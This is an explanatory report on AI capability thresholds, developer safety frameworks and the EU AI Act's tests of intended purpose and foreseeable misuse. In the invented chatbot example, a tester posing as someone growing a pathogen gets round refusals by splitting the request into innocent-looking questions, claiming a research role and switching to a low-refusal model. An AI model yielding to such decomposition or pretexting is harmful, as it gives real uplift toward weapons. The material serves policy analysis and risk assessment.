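# AI capability thresholds under intended use and under adversarial misuse

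## What capability thresholds and risk labels are

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI system needs extra safeguards or its developer takes on extra duties. Most published thresholds concern severe harm. Under a typical one, if a model can give real help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon, its developer must guard it more closely before release. A risk label is the category a system receives after assessment, such as "high-risk" in European Union law, or "High" and "Critical" at OpenAI.

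Anyone who assigns such a label has to assume something about how people will use the system. They may use it as its provider intended, carelessly, or to do harm. If a model can write both a cover letter and malicious software, the risk it poses differs greatly across these cases. This raises the question of whether a label assigned for one kind of use is still right for another.

### Ability, and the conditions under which it appears

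A model is a computer program, usually trained on large amounts of data, that turns an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer. A system is the product that people use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. The difference matters because a filter can block output that the model is able to produce.

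*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries, defines capabilities as the tasks an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because a model that fails a hard laboratory question in a single plain chat may get it right with a search tool, more computing time and twenty attempts. Testers use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out what a model can do through settings, tools, prompting and further training. Too little elicitation results in under-elicitation, where a test shows less ability than a real user could obtain.

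How much difference a model makes depends on its ability and on whether the same help is available elsewhere. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. Amazon's baseline, for example, is publicly available research and tools such as internet search, so a chatbot that only repeats a textbook provides no uplift. Some companies describe the risk they will accept in terms of marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. By that measure, a very capable model can add little risk if several rivals already offer the same capabilities.

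Safeguards are measures that stop an existing ability from being misused. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of developers' safety policies, lists the arguments OpenAI would accept that safeguards are sufficient: the model keeps refusing when users try to get around its refusals, monitoring catches malicious users in time, and only trusted people have access. These safeguards do not change the model's underlying ability. For that reason, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes capability thresholds as marking abilities that may pose unacceptable risk "absent mitigation measures". Assessors first ask what the model could do without safeguards. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk.

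The Forum's brief describes the main alternatives to capability thresholds. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss a dangerous model that is small and efficient and include a large one that is harmless. A limit on risk itself, stated as a probability and a severity, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators set such limits using long records of failures, which AI lacks. Meta has tried starting from catastrophic outcomes and asking whether a model would uniquely enable them. The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise and reports that they are the most common type in developers' frameworks. It also acknowledges that, used alone, they may miss how the context in which people use a system changes its impact.

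### What crossing a threshold sets in motion

The documents that contain these thresholds are most often called frontier AI safety frameworks or policies, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. They centre on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which require the developer to take certain steps if testing shows that a model has reached a certain ability.

The company must usually put safeguards in place before release. It may also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. In the most serious cases, it must hold back the release or stop developing the model until adequate protections exist. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, compares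 the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment, eleven contain measures to secure the weights, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Companies attach different consequences to the same risk label, so comparing their labels is close to meaningless without looking up what each one triggers. In the policy versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, a "High" rating meant that Meta would not release the model, that OpenAI required safeguards and security controls, and that Microsoft required further review and mitigations. The European "high-risk" category differs again because it depends largely on what a system is for.

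A strict label does not always mean that someone has demonstrated the ability. In 2025, several developers said that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. They applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In the second case, the label reflects the limits of the tests at least as much as the model's capability.

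### Three assumptions about use

The intended purpose of a system is the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour, and it requires no bad intent. Adversarial misuse is deliberate use by someone who wants to cause harm and works to get the needed help from the system. Such a person keeps trying after a refusal, and may reword the request, split it into pieces, open new accounts or, if the weights can be downloaded, retrain the model.

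People drew distinctions of this kind before any developer had published a framework. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, a set of recommendations for the American standards agency NIST, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked organisations to identify unintended uses and misuses of their systems. They cited "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the European Union's draft AI Act as language that such guidance should fit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) list adversarial misuse, system failures and unintended consequences as separate ways that severe harm can occur.

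An invented example shows how much the labels can differ. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose chatbot to help with office work. Its website shows people drafting letters and summarising reports, and its terms of use forbid anything illegal. An assessor who assumes that people will use the chatbot as the company describes and follow its terms checks whether the summaries are accurate, finds an occasional made-up date, and labels the chatbot low-risk.

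A colleague of hers asks what people will do with it anyway. Someone will ask whether they can safely double the dose of a painkiller. A manager will paste in sixty job applications and ask for the best five. Neither means harm, but a wrong dose can injure and a skewed shortlist can discriminate. The colleague chooses a moderate risk label and asks for warnings and perhaps a block on ranking applicants.

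Now suppose that a tester poses as someone who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen, using the same chatbot with the same company description. It refuses the first request. The tester then breaks the request into forty innocent-looking questions, claims to be a vaccine researcher, and finally switches to a test version of the model that almost never refuses. If the answers would help a novice much more than a search engine and a textbook would, the label is "High" or its equivalent.

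An assessment of intended use can be stricter than a test for adversarial misuse. Suppose the product used a much weaker model, with hardly any biology in its training, and was sold to employers for ranking job applicants. A tester acting as an attacker would find nothing useful, but an assessor looking only at the intended purpose would have every reason to be strict, because the harm arises when everybody uses the product exactly as advertised. Raman and colleagues list large-scale illegal discrimination through downstream applications as an example of an intolerable risk, alongside attacks with weapons of mass destruction. This product would cross no threshold in a framework that covers only weapons and hacking.

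### From company policies to law

METR dates the idea of a frontier safety policy to its own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later the same year. Both policies were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and would not develop or deploy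 the model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below them. A day later, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

The Seoul text is loose on the two points that matter most for labels, which are what a company assesses and what kind of user it assumes. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment, so one signatory can assess a bare model while another assesses a finished product with all its safeguards on. The commitments refer to "foreseeable use and misuse" but don't separately mention a determined attacker. The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gave "misuse of technology by bad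 actors" as its example of a risk that the frameworks would measure. The wording covers both careless and malicious users, and each company could decide how much effort to assume they would make.

Four more companies joined later. Some signatories never produced the kind of framework they had promised. IBM, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, summarised its existing governance practices instead. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison contain capability thresholds. The other three, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, all take the use case into account. Naver decides whether to restrict access to a system or withhold it partly according to its use case, Cohere adapts its mitigations to the setting in which a customer deploys the model, and NVIDIA's risk categories depend in part on the intended use. These examples show that a developer can build its policy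 around what a system is for, though three companies are too few to prove a pattern.

Only seven of the twelve policies state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities during testing. METR notes that Magic and xAI have thresholds but no such commitment, and that both rely heavily on benchmark scores. This gap matters because weak testing can make a dangerous model appear to fall below a threshold.

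It is also uncertain how far companies keep voluntary promises. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier promises inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on the security of model weights, which is one of the main protections they are supposed to strengthen when a model crosses a threshold.

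Thresholds began to enter law in 2025. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, and Bengio and colleagues expected full enforcement from mid-2026. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers set these thresholds themselves, but the statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

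Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions.

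## Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in European law

Developers base their own frameworks on what a model can do. For most products, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, starts instead from the product's intended purpose, which the company selling it has a large say in. European Parliament Research's note *AI Act* (2025) describes risk-based rules for AI systems, which include the "high-risk" label, and capability-based rules for general-purpose models.

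The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. The deployer is the company, public body or professional that uses it.

### The two definitions

A provider's sales brochure counts as much as its manual when officials work out what a system is for. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, lists promotional material and statements alongside the instructions and technical documentation. It also includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in the intended purpose. If the small print forbids a use that the sales team promotes, both are evidence of the system's intended purpose.

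Under the Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Those systems include other AI systems, so the definition could cover an automated agent that uses a tool for a job the tool's provider never intended. A use within the intended purpose cannot also be misuse.

The terms "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" come from European product-safety law. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 defines a device's intended purpose as the use stated in its label, instructions or sales material. The Machinery Directive of 2006 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A typical case is a worker who reaches past a guard to clear a jam because stopping the machine takes too long. A manufacturer can plan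 for such misuse because a press does one job and people misuse it in a limited number of ways. Both terms apply fairly well to software that reads X-rays, but they are harder to apply to a program that will attempt almost any task a user types.

### How a system gets the label

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes by which an AI system is classified as high-risk. The product-safety route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law already requires an outside body to check that product. AI used in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws.

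The use-case route runs through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Nearly every entry begins with "AI systems intended to be used". The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering job applications or evaluating candidates.

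A system in one of these areas is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

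In July 2026 lawmakers tied the product-safety route more closely to purpose. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify. Regardless of purpose, a component still counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety.

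Neither route includes a test of what else the system could do, and Annex III has no entry for weapons or hacking. A chatbot that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen would not be classified as high-risk for that reason, even if a tester could easily obtain the help. The Commission can add use cases to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight existing areas, so adding weapons would take new legislation.

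### When the provider must consider misuse

Misuse becomes relevant once a system is classified as high-risk. Article 9 then requires the provider to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. The provider first identifies the known and foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. It then estimates the risks that may arise from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, adds findings from monitoring the system after sale, and takes measures that leave a residual risk it can judge acceptable. The instructions for use must also warn of foreseeable misuse that could cause harm, and human oversight must aim to reduce the risks from such misuse.

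The provider of a tool for shortlisting job applicants, for example, would have to consider that a manager might use it to decide whom to dismiss. The provider of a chatbot that falls outside both routes has no such duty under Article 9, even if people misuse the chatbot every day.

Article 9 requires the provider to adopt measures against the risks identified under intended use, and does not mention misuse at that point. Recital 65 is broader and describes mitigation in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. Together, the two passages suggest that a provider must address risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, though a provider that wanted to do less would have some support in the text. Article 9 also covers only risks that the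 provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the thresholds used in testing must suit the intended purpose.

### Whether a deliberate attack counts

The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not mention intent. Whether it covers someone who sets out to do harm depends on how broadly one reads "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", and there are credible arguments on both sides.

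One can argue from the plain wording that attackers are included, because crime is human behaviour and any developer of a popular chatbot can foresee that some users will try to prompt it into answering requests it is meant to refuse. The 2026 amendments give this reading some support. In recital 12 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council count "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of safeguards "without significant technical modification" as foreseeable misuse, which includes deliberate evasion of a filter. Rewording a request would fall within the recital's rough limit on effort, but retraining a model from downloaded weights probably would not. However, recital 12 explains a new ban on certain sexual images, and lawmakers did not extend its wording to the high-risk rules.

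One argument for excluding attackers from "foreseeable misuse" is the history of the term. Machinery law was concerned with haste, habit and inattention, and recital 65 of the AI Act repeats its phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". Another is that Article 15 covers attackers separately, by requiring high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, for example by corrupting the training data. Recital 110, which concerns general-purpose models, also refers to "intentional misuse", which suggests that lawmakers used a separate phrase when they meant deliberate misuse.

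The argument from Article 15 is weaker than it looks, because that article deals with outsiders who tamper with a system, and a paying customer who asks for harmful help through his own account is not an unauthorised third party. If foreseeable misuse also excluded his requests, the high-risk rules would barely address them. The inclusive reading therefore seems better for easy and well-known tricks, but it becomes harder to defend as the attacker's skill and effort grow, because the word "reasonably" has to exclude some misuse. Courts have not yet considered the question, since Article 9 does not apply until December 2027. Their answer will affect what providers of high-risk systems must do, but not which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 contains no test of misuse.

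### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would stop providers from avoiding the high-risk label by writing very little or by adding a sentence to their terms of service, even if the label depends on what they write.

Under the draft, a system's intended purpose depends on how the provider presents it across all its materials, including contracts, usage policies and advertising. If those materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would deem its intended purpose to include high-risk uses, and the system would be high-risk. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough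 if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), this "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The draft also blurs the line between the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It repeats that misuse lies outside the intended purpose, yet it uses foreseeability and capability to help decide what that purpose is. A provider that never mentions recruitment could therefore be treated as intending its system for recruitment because it did not exclude that use.

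Whether Article 3 supports this is debatable. A brochure that offers help with "any office task" arguably specifies recruitment among other things. But if a product's materials are merely vague, the Commission would be inferring an intention that the provider never stated. The draft also affects only the uses that the Act already lists, so a broadly marketed chatbot could become high-risk because employers might use it to rank applicants, but not because someone might use it to design a weapon.

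The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects national market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading. It also reports that the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and promised a final version by the end of the year. That version does not seem to have appeared by mid-November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to draft guidance.

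### A general assistant used to screen job applicants

The manager who pastes sixty job applications into an office chatbot and asks for the best five is using it to evaluate candidates, which is an Annex III use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk tool. The exemption for preparatory work is unlikely to apply, because ranking people by how well they would do a job looks very much like profiling. It also makes no difference that she reads the shortlist and makes the final choice herself. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether it is classed as high-risk.

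How the chatbot's maker presented it determines which company has the provider's duties. If the maker's website shows recruiters drawing up shortlists, or offers the chatbot for every kind of business task without consistently excluding recruitment, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system under the draft guidelines. The employer is then only a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and tell applicants that it is using such a system, but it does not have to certify the software.

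If the maker has clearly ruled out recruitment in all its materials, the chatbot is not high-risk as sold, and the manager is misusing it. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. (The same happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.) The employer would then need a risk-management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU's database.

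CEE Legal Matters, a legal magazine, discusses a similar case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a customer company does it anyway. The magazine treats this as a change of purpose for that customer. It quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who says the provisions could be a "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

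That outcome is less certain than the quotation suggests. The Act ties the intended purpose to what the provider has written, and a manager typing into a chat window does not change that text. One could argue that a single afternoon of screening breaches the terms of service without modifying the purpose, and that only an organised practice, such as a standing instruction to the whole personnel department, would modify it. The opposite argument is that deployers hardly ever rewrite a provider's materials, so the rule would have little effect unless a change in use could count as a modification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

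The employer may also get no help from the chatbot's maker. Normally the original maker must cooperate with the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes supplying documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted technical access for testing, and they allow fines for a maker that does not comply. But the maker owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn the system into a high-risk one, an exception that has been in the Act since 2024 and that the amendments kept. A careful exclusion therefore keeps the maker's product from being classed as high-risk and also removes the duty to cooperate. The employer still has to document a system whose training it knows little about. In practice, it would probably have to stop using the chatbot for recruitment or buy a product that its provider sells for that purpose.

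### The separate track for powerful models

The model underneath the chatbot falls under different rules. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different kinds of task well, however its provider brings it to market. Some of these models are also classified as having "systemic risk", which gives their providers further duties. That classification does not depend on the provider's stated purpose.

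A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore moves as the field advances. To make it workable, under Article 51 a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), unless its provider shows otherwise. A provider whose model passes this threshold must notify the Commission, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and it can amend the threshold.

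A systemic risk is specific to these high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on the model. The relevant harms include reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety and public security. Recital 110 gives examples that Annex III lacks, such as offensive cyber capabilities and lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. The chatbot that can help grow a pathogen therefore comes under the Act through its model, if the model is advanced enough.

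Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model on purpose. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack. The Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail, including how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

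One product can therefore have both labels, just one or neither. A company that builds a very capable model and sells a chatbot based on it must test the model against attackers, but the chatbot's classification still depends on how the company says customers should use it. The 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office the single supervisor for most such combinations when the same company or group develops both the model and the product. They exclude some areas, such as AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

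### Criticism of intended purpose, and the replies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its "capability to serve a variety of purposes", but it defines intended purpose by a specific context of use. Much of the legal criticism comes from that mismatch. A company that makes a general-purpose assistant has no specific context to declare, so someone has to supply one. Critics object to the results, but they differ in whose interests they are defending.

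DLA Piper is concerned about providers, many of which advertise their assistants for personnel work, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch on Annex III. Under the draft guidelines, these companies may be unable to avoid the high-risk label through a carve-out in their terms. They would have to take clear steps to exclude high-risk uses across all relevant documentation, and the firm thinks this may be hard to do. If the firm is right, most general assistants could be labelled high-risk, and the label would no longer distinguish a recruitment tool from a word processor with a chat window. Scannell warns that customers could inherit a manufacturer's obligations because of how their staff use a tool.

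The Commission's draft contains an answer to the first complaint. Providers write their own materials, so they can avoid the label by stating limits and keeping to them. A company that advertises its assistant to recruiters has little reason to object to being treated as a supplier of recruitment software. The answer is less persuasive for a provider that says little about particular uses, because the draft would require it to anticipate and exclude each high-risk use.

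Article 25 places the duties on the customer that chose the use. An employer that uses a general assistant for hiring knows which posts it is filling and who has applied, while the maker may not even know that the assistant is being used for hiring. This is a good reason to hold the employer responsible for how it selects people, but a weaker reason to make it document the software, especially when the maker has ruled out high-risk uses and so has no duty to help the employer.

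The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by level of risk. Parliament and the Council later accepted part of the criticism by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, so the Act no longer relied on intended purpose alone. They kept intended purpose as a basis for regulating AI systems, where it covers harms that a capability test would miss, such as unfair rankings of applicants by a weak but widely used program.

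The newest part of the Act covers both intended purpose and foreseeable outcomes. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. Whatever the stated purpose, a provider also breaks the ban if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct reported misuse. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that capability alone does not trigger the ban, and that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

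This ban shows that EU lawmakers can write a rule for general-purpose products that does not depend on how the provider describes them. The same approach would be difficult to extend to all of Annex III. A tester can decide whether an image is forbidden by looking at it. But whether a ranking of job applicants is discriminatory depends on the post, the applicants and what the employer does with the list, and the tester of a general assistant has none of that information.

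### When the high-risk rules apply

The obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards providers were supposed to follow did not exist. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

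The high-risk obligations apply to a system put on sale before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool launched in November 2027, and the tool's provider might never have to meet the high-risk requirements if it made no significant design changes. General assistants change far more often, and their providers will have to work out which updates count as significant design changes.

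## Thresholds defined by what a malicious user could do

A provider's description of its product decides most cases under the AI Act, but it doesn't affect the thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each set thresholds at the point where a model would meaningfully help someone who wants to cause serious harm. Their thresholds for biological weapons and hacking look similar but differ in who the attacker is, what that person could have done without the model, and how much harm must follow. Any of these differences can decide whether a model gets the stricter label.

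### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one. It has committed to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. The April 2025 framework is still in use. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and in August *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to a model called Astra, for which OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for hacking.

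OpenAI closely tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that would be immediate or impossible to repair, and that people could not already cause without frontier AI. The ability must also be measurable. A biased tool for ranking job applicants does not meet these criteria, partly because employers already discriminated without AI.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The name is easily confused with OpenAI's Critical level, but Google's critical level for hacking is closer to OpenAI's High. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording used by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found no equivalent at Google or Anthropic to OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for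 harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for weapons but none for hacking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Anthropic has two chemical and biological levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of both, gives the wording of CB-1. Anthropic changed CB-2 in May, and *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes the new version.

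Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. An earlier version of its policy stated that the right threshold was not yet clear. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving that question, although Anthropic still tests for hacking ability. The policy changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, do not include a new threshold for hacking.

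The table breaks each threshold into its parts. "Off" in the last column means assessors judge the model as if it had no added refusals, monitoring or access limits.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline | Size of harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021, with unlimited access | None in the wording | Off |
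| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or the model alone with laboratory equipment | Expert: develop a highly dangerous new threat. Model alone: complete the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat | None stated | For the expert, comparable to the most dangerous class of known agents | Off |
| Google tracked level, weapons | People or groups with low to medium resources | Carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in one of Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI | Significant but not severe | Off |
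| Google critical level, weapons | Same as the tracked level | Same as the tracked level | No generative AI | Severe | Off |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a known weapon, and deploy it | None stated | Potentially catastrophic, no figure | Off, by implication |
| Anthropic CB-2 | None named; the model stands in for a world-leading specialist | Develop a new weapon from start to finish | None stated | No figure | Off, by implication |
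| OpenAI High, hacking | None named | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of software flaws | None stated | None in the wording | Off |
| OpenAI Critical, hacking | The model with tools, acting alone or from a general goal | Break into many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack | None stated | None in the wording | Off |
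| Google critical level, hacking | None named | High-impact cyberattacks | No generative AI | Severe | Off |
| Anthropic, hacking | No threshold | | | | |

Google and OpenAI make clear that they measure a model's abilities before considering its safeguards. Anthropic's framework implies the same order, because its levels are meant to determine whether a model needs more safeguards.

### Who the attacker is

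The novices in these documents have some training. OpenAI uses the term for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. A model that helps only biology graduates could therefore cross both companies' lower thresholds.

Google classifies attackers by resources rather than skill, so an experienced virologist who works alone with little money is a low-resourced actor. If a model saved her months of work on a known pathogen, that could count towards Google's threshold, but it would not count towards OpenAI's High level, which covers only novices.

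OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, makes this gap easier to see. It sorts models into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the wording of the High threshold and Tier 3 that of Critical. Tier 1 includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers for them, and its examples include step-by-step procedures with specific parameters. A model could therefore give an expert a good deal of help in making a known agent and still be in the lowest tier. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, since an expert may well be able to make a known agent without AI. But the case is weaker if many experts are held back only by time and tedious laboratory problems, which a model could reduce.

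Anthropic's revision of CB-2 also changed the actor. The older wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, according to ConductAtlas, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The new threshold looks harder to reach. If a model halved the time a team of competent biologists needed but could not replace the one specialist they lacked, an assessor could fairly have called that significant help under the older wording, but it would not meet the new threshold. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic considers the change a clarification. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes it as a revision that will "better track the threat model of concern".

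The companies' thresholds also differ in how much the attacker has to accomplish. For OpenAI's High level, a novice only has to create the threat, whereas for Anthropic's CB-1, the novice must make or obtain a weapon and then deploy it. Growing a pathogen and spreading it take different skills, so a model that was good at teaching only the first could reach High but not CB-1.

### How many novices

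*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people with the right background seriously try to make a weapon each year. If the model enables one novice in ten thousand, the chance that any of the ten succeeds is about one in a thousand. If it enables most novices, several of the ten will probably succeed.

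OpenAI associates the High level with a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state groups. An extra chance of one in a thousand per year is hard to describe that way, so OpenAI probably has a much larger share of novices in mind, though how much larger is unclear. The strictest reading would also be almost impossible to check by experiment, because even if the model enabled one novice in ten thousand, a trial with a hundred volunteers would nearly always end without a success.

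Anthropic avoids part of the problem by writing "significantly help" where OpenAI writes "enables". An assessor can find that a model has greatly improved people's work even if none of them finishes the weapon. She still has to decide how much help is significant, and two careful assessors could disagree.

### A baseline fixed in 2021

An assessor applies OpenAI's biological High threshold by comparing a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Because this baseline is fixed, it excludes the many capable chatbots available to a novice by 2026, including some that he can download and run himself.

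Comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date makes assessors count the whole increase in danger since then. It also prevents a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because a rival's is just as helpful. If assessors instead compared each model with whatever was available that month, ten small steps could add up to a large increase in danger without any one of them crossing a threshold.

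The drawback is that the label becomes less informative over time. Once ordinary models far exceed what people could do in 2021, nearly every new one will be High, whether or not it adds a new danger. The comparison also becomes harder to carry out, because a proper control group needs search results without AI-written answers, and ideally without anything published after 2021.

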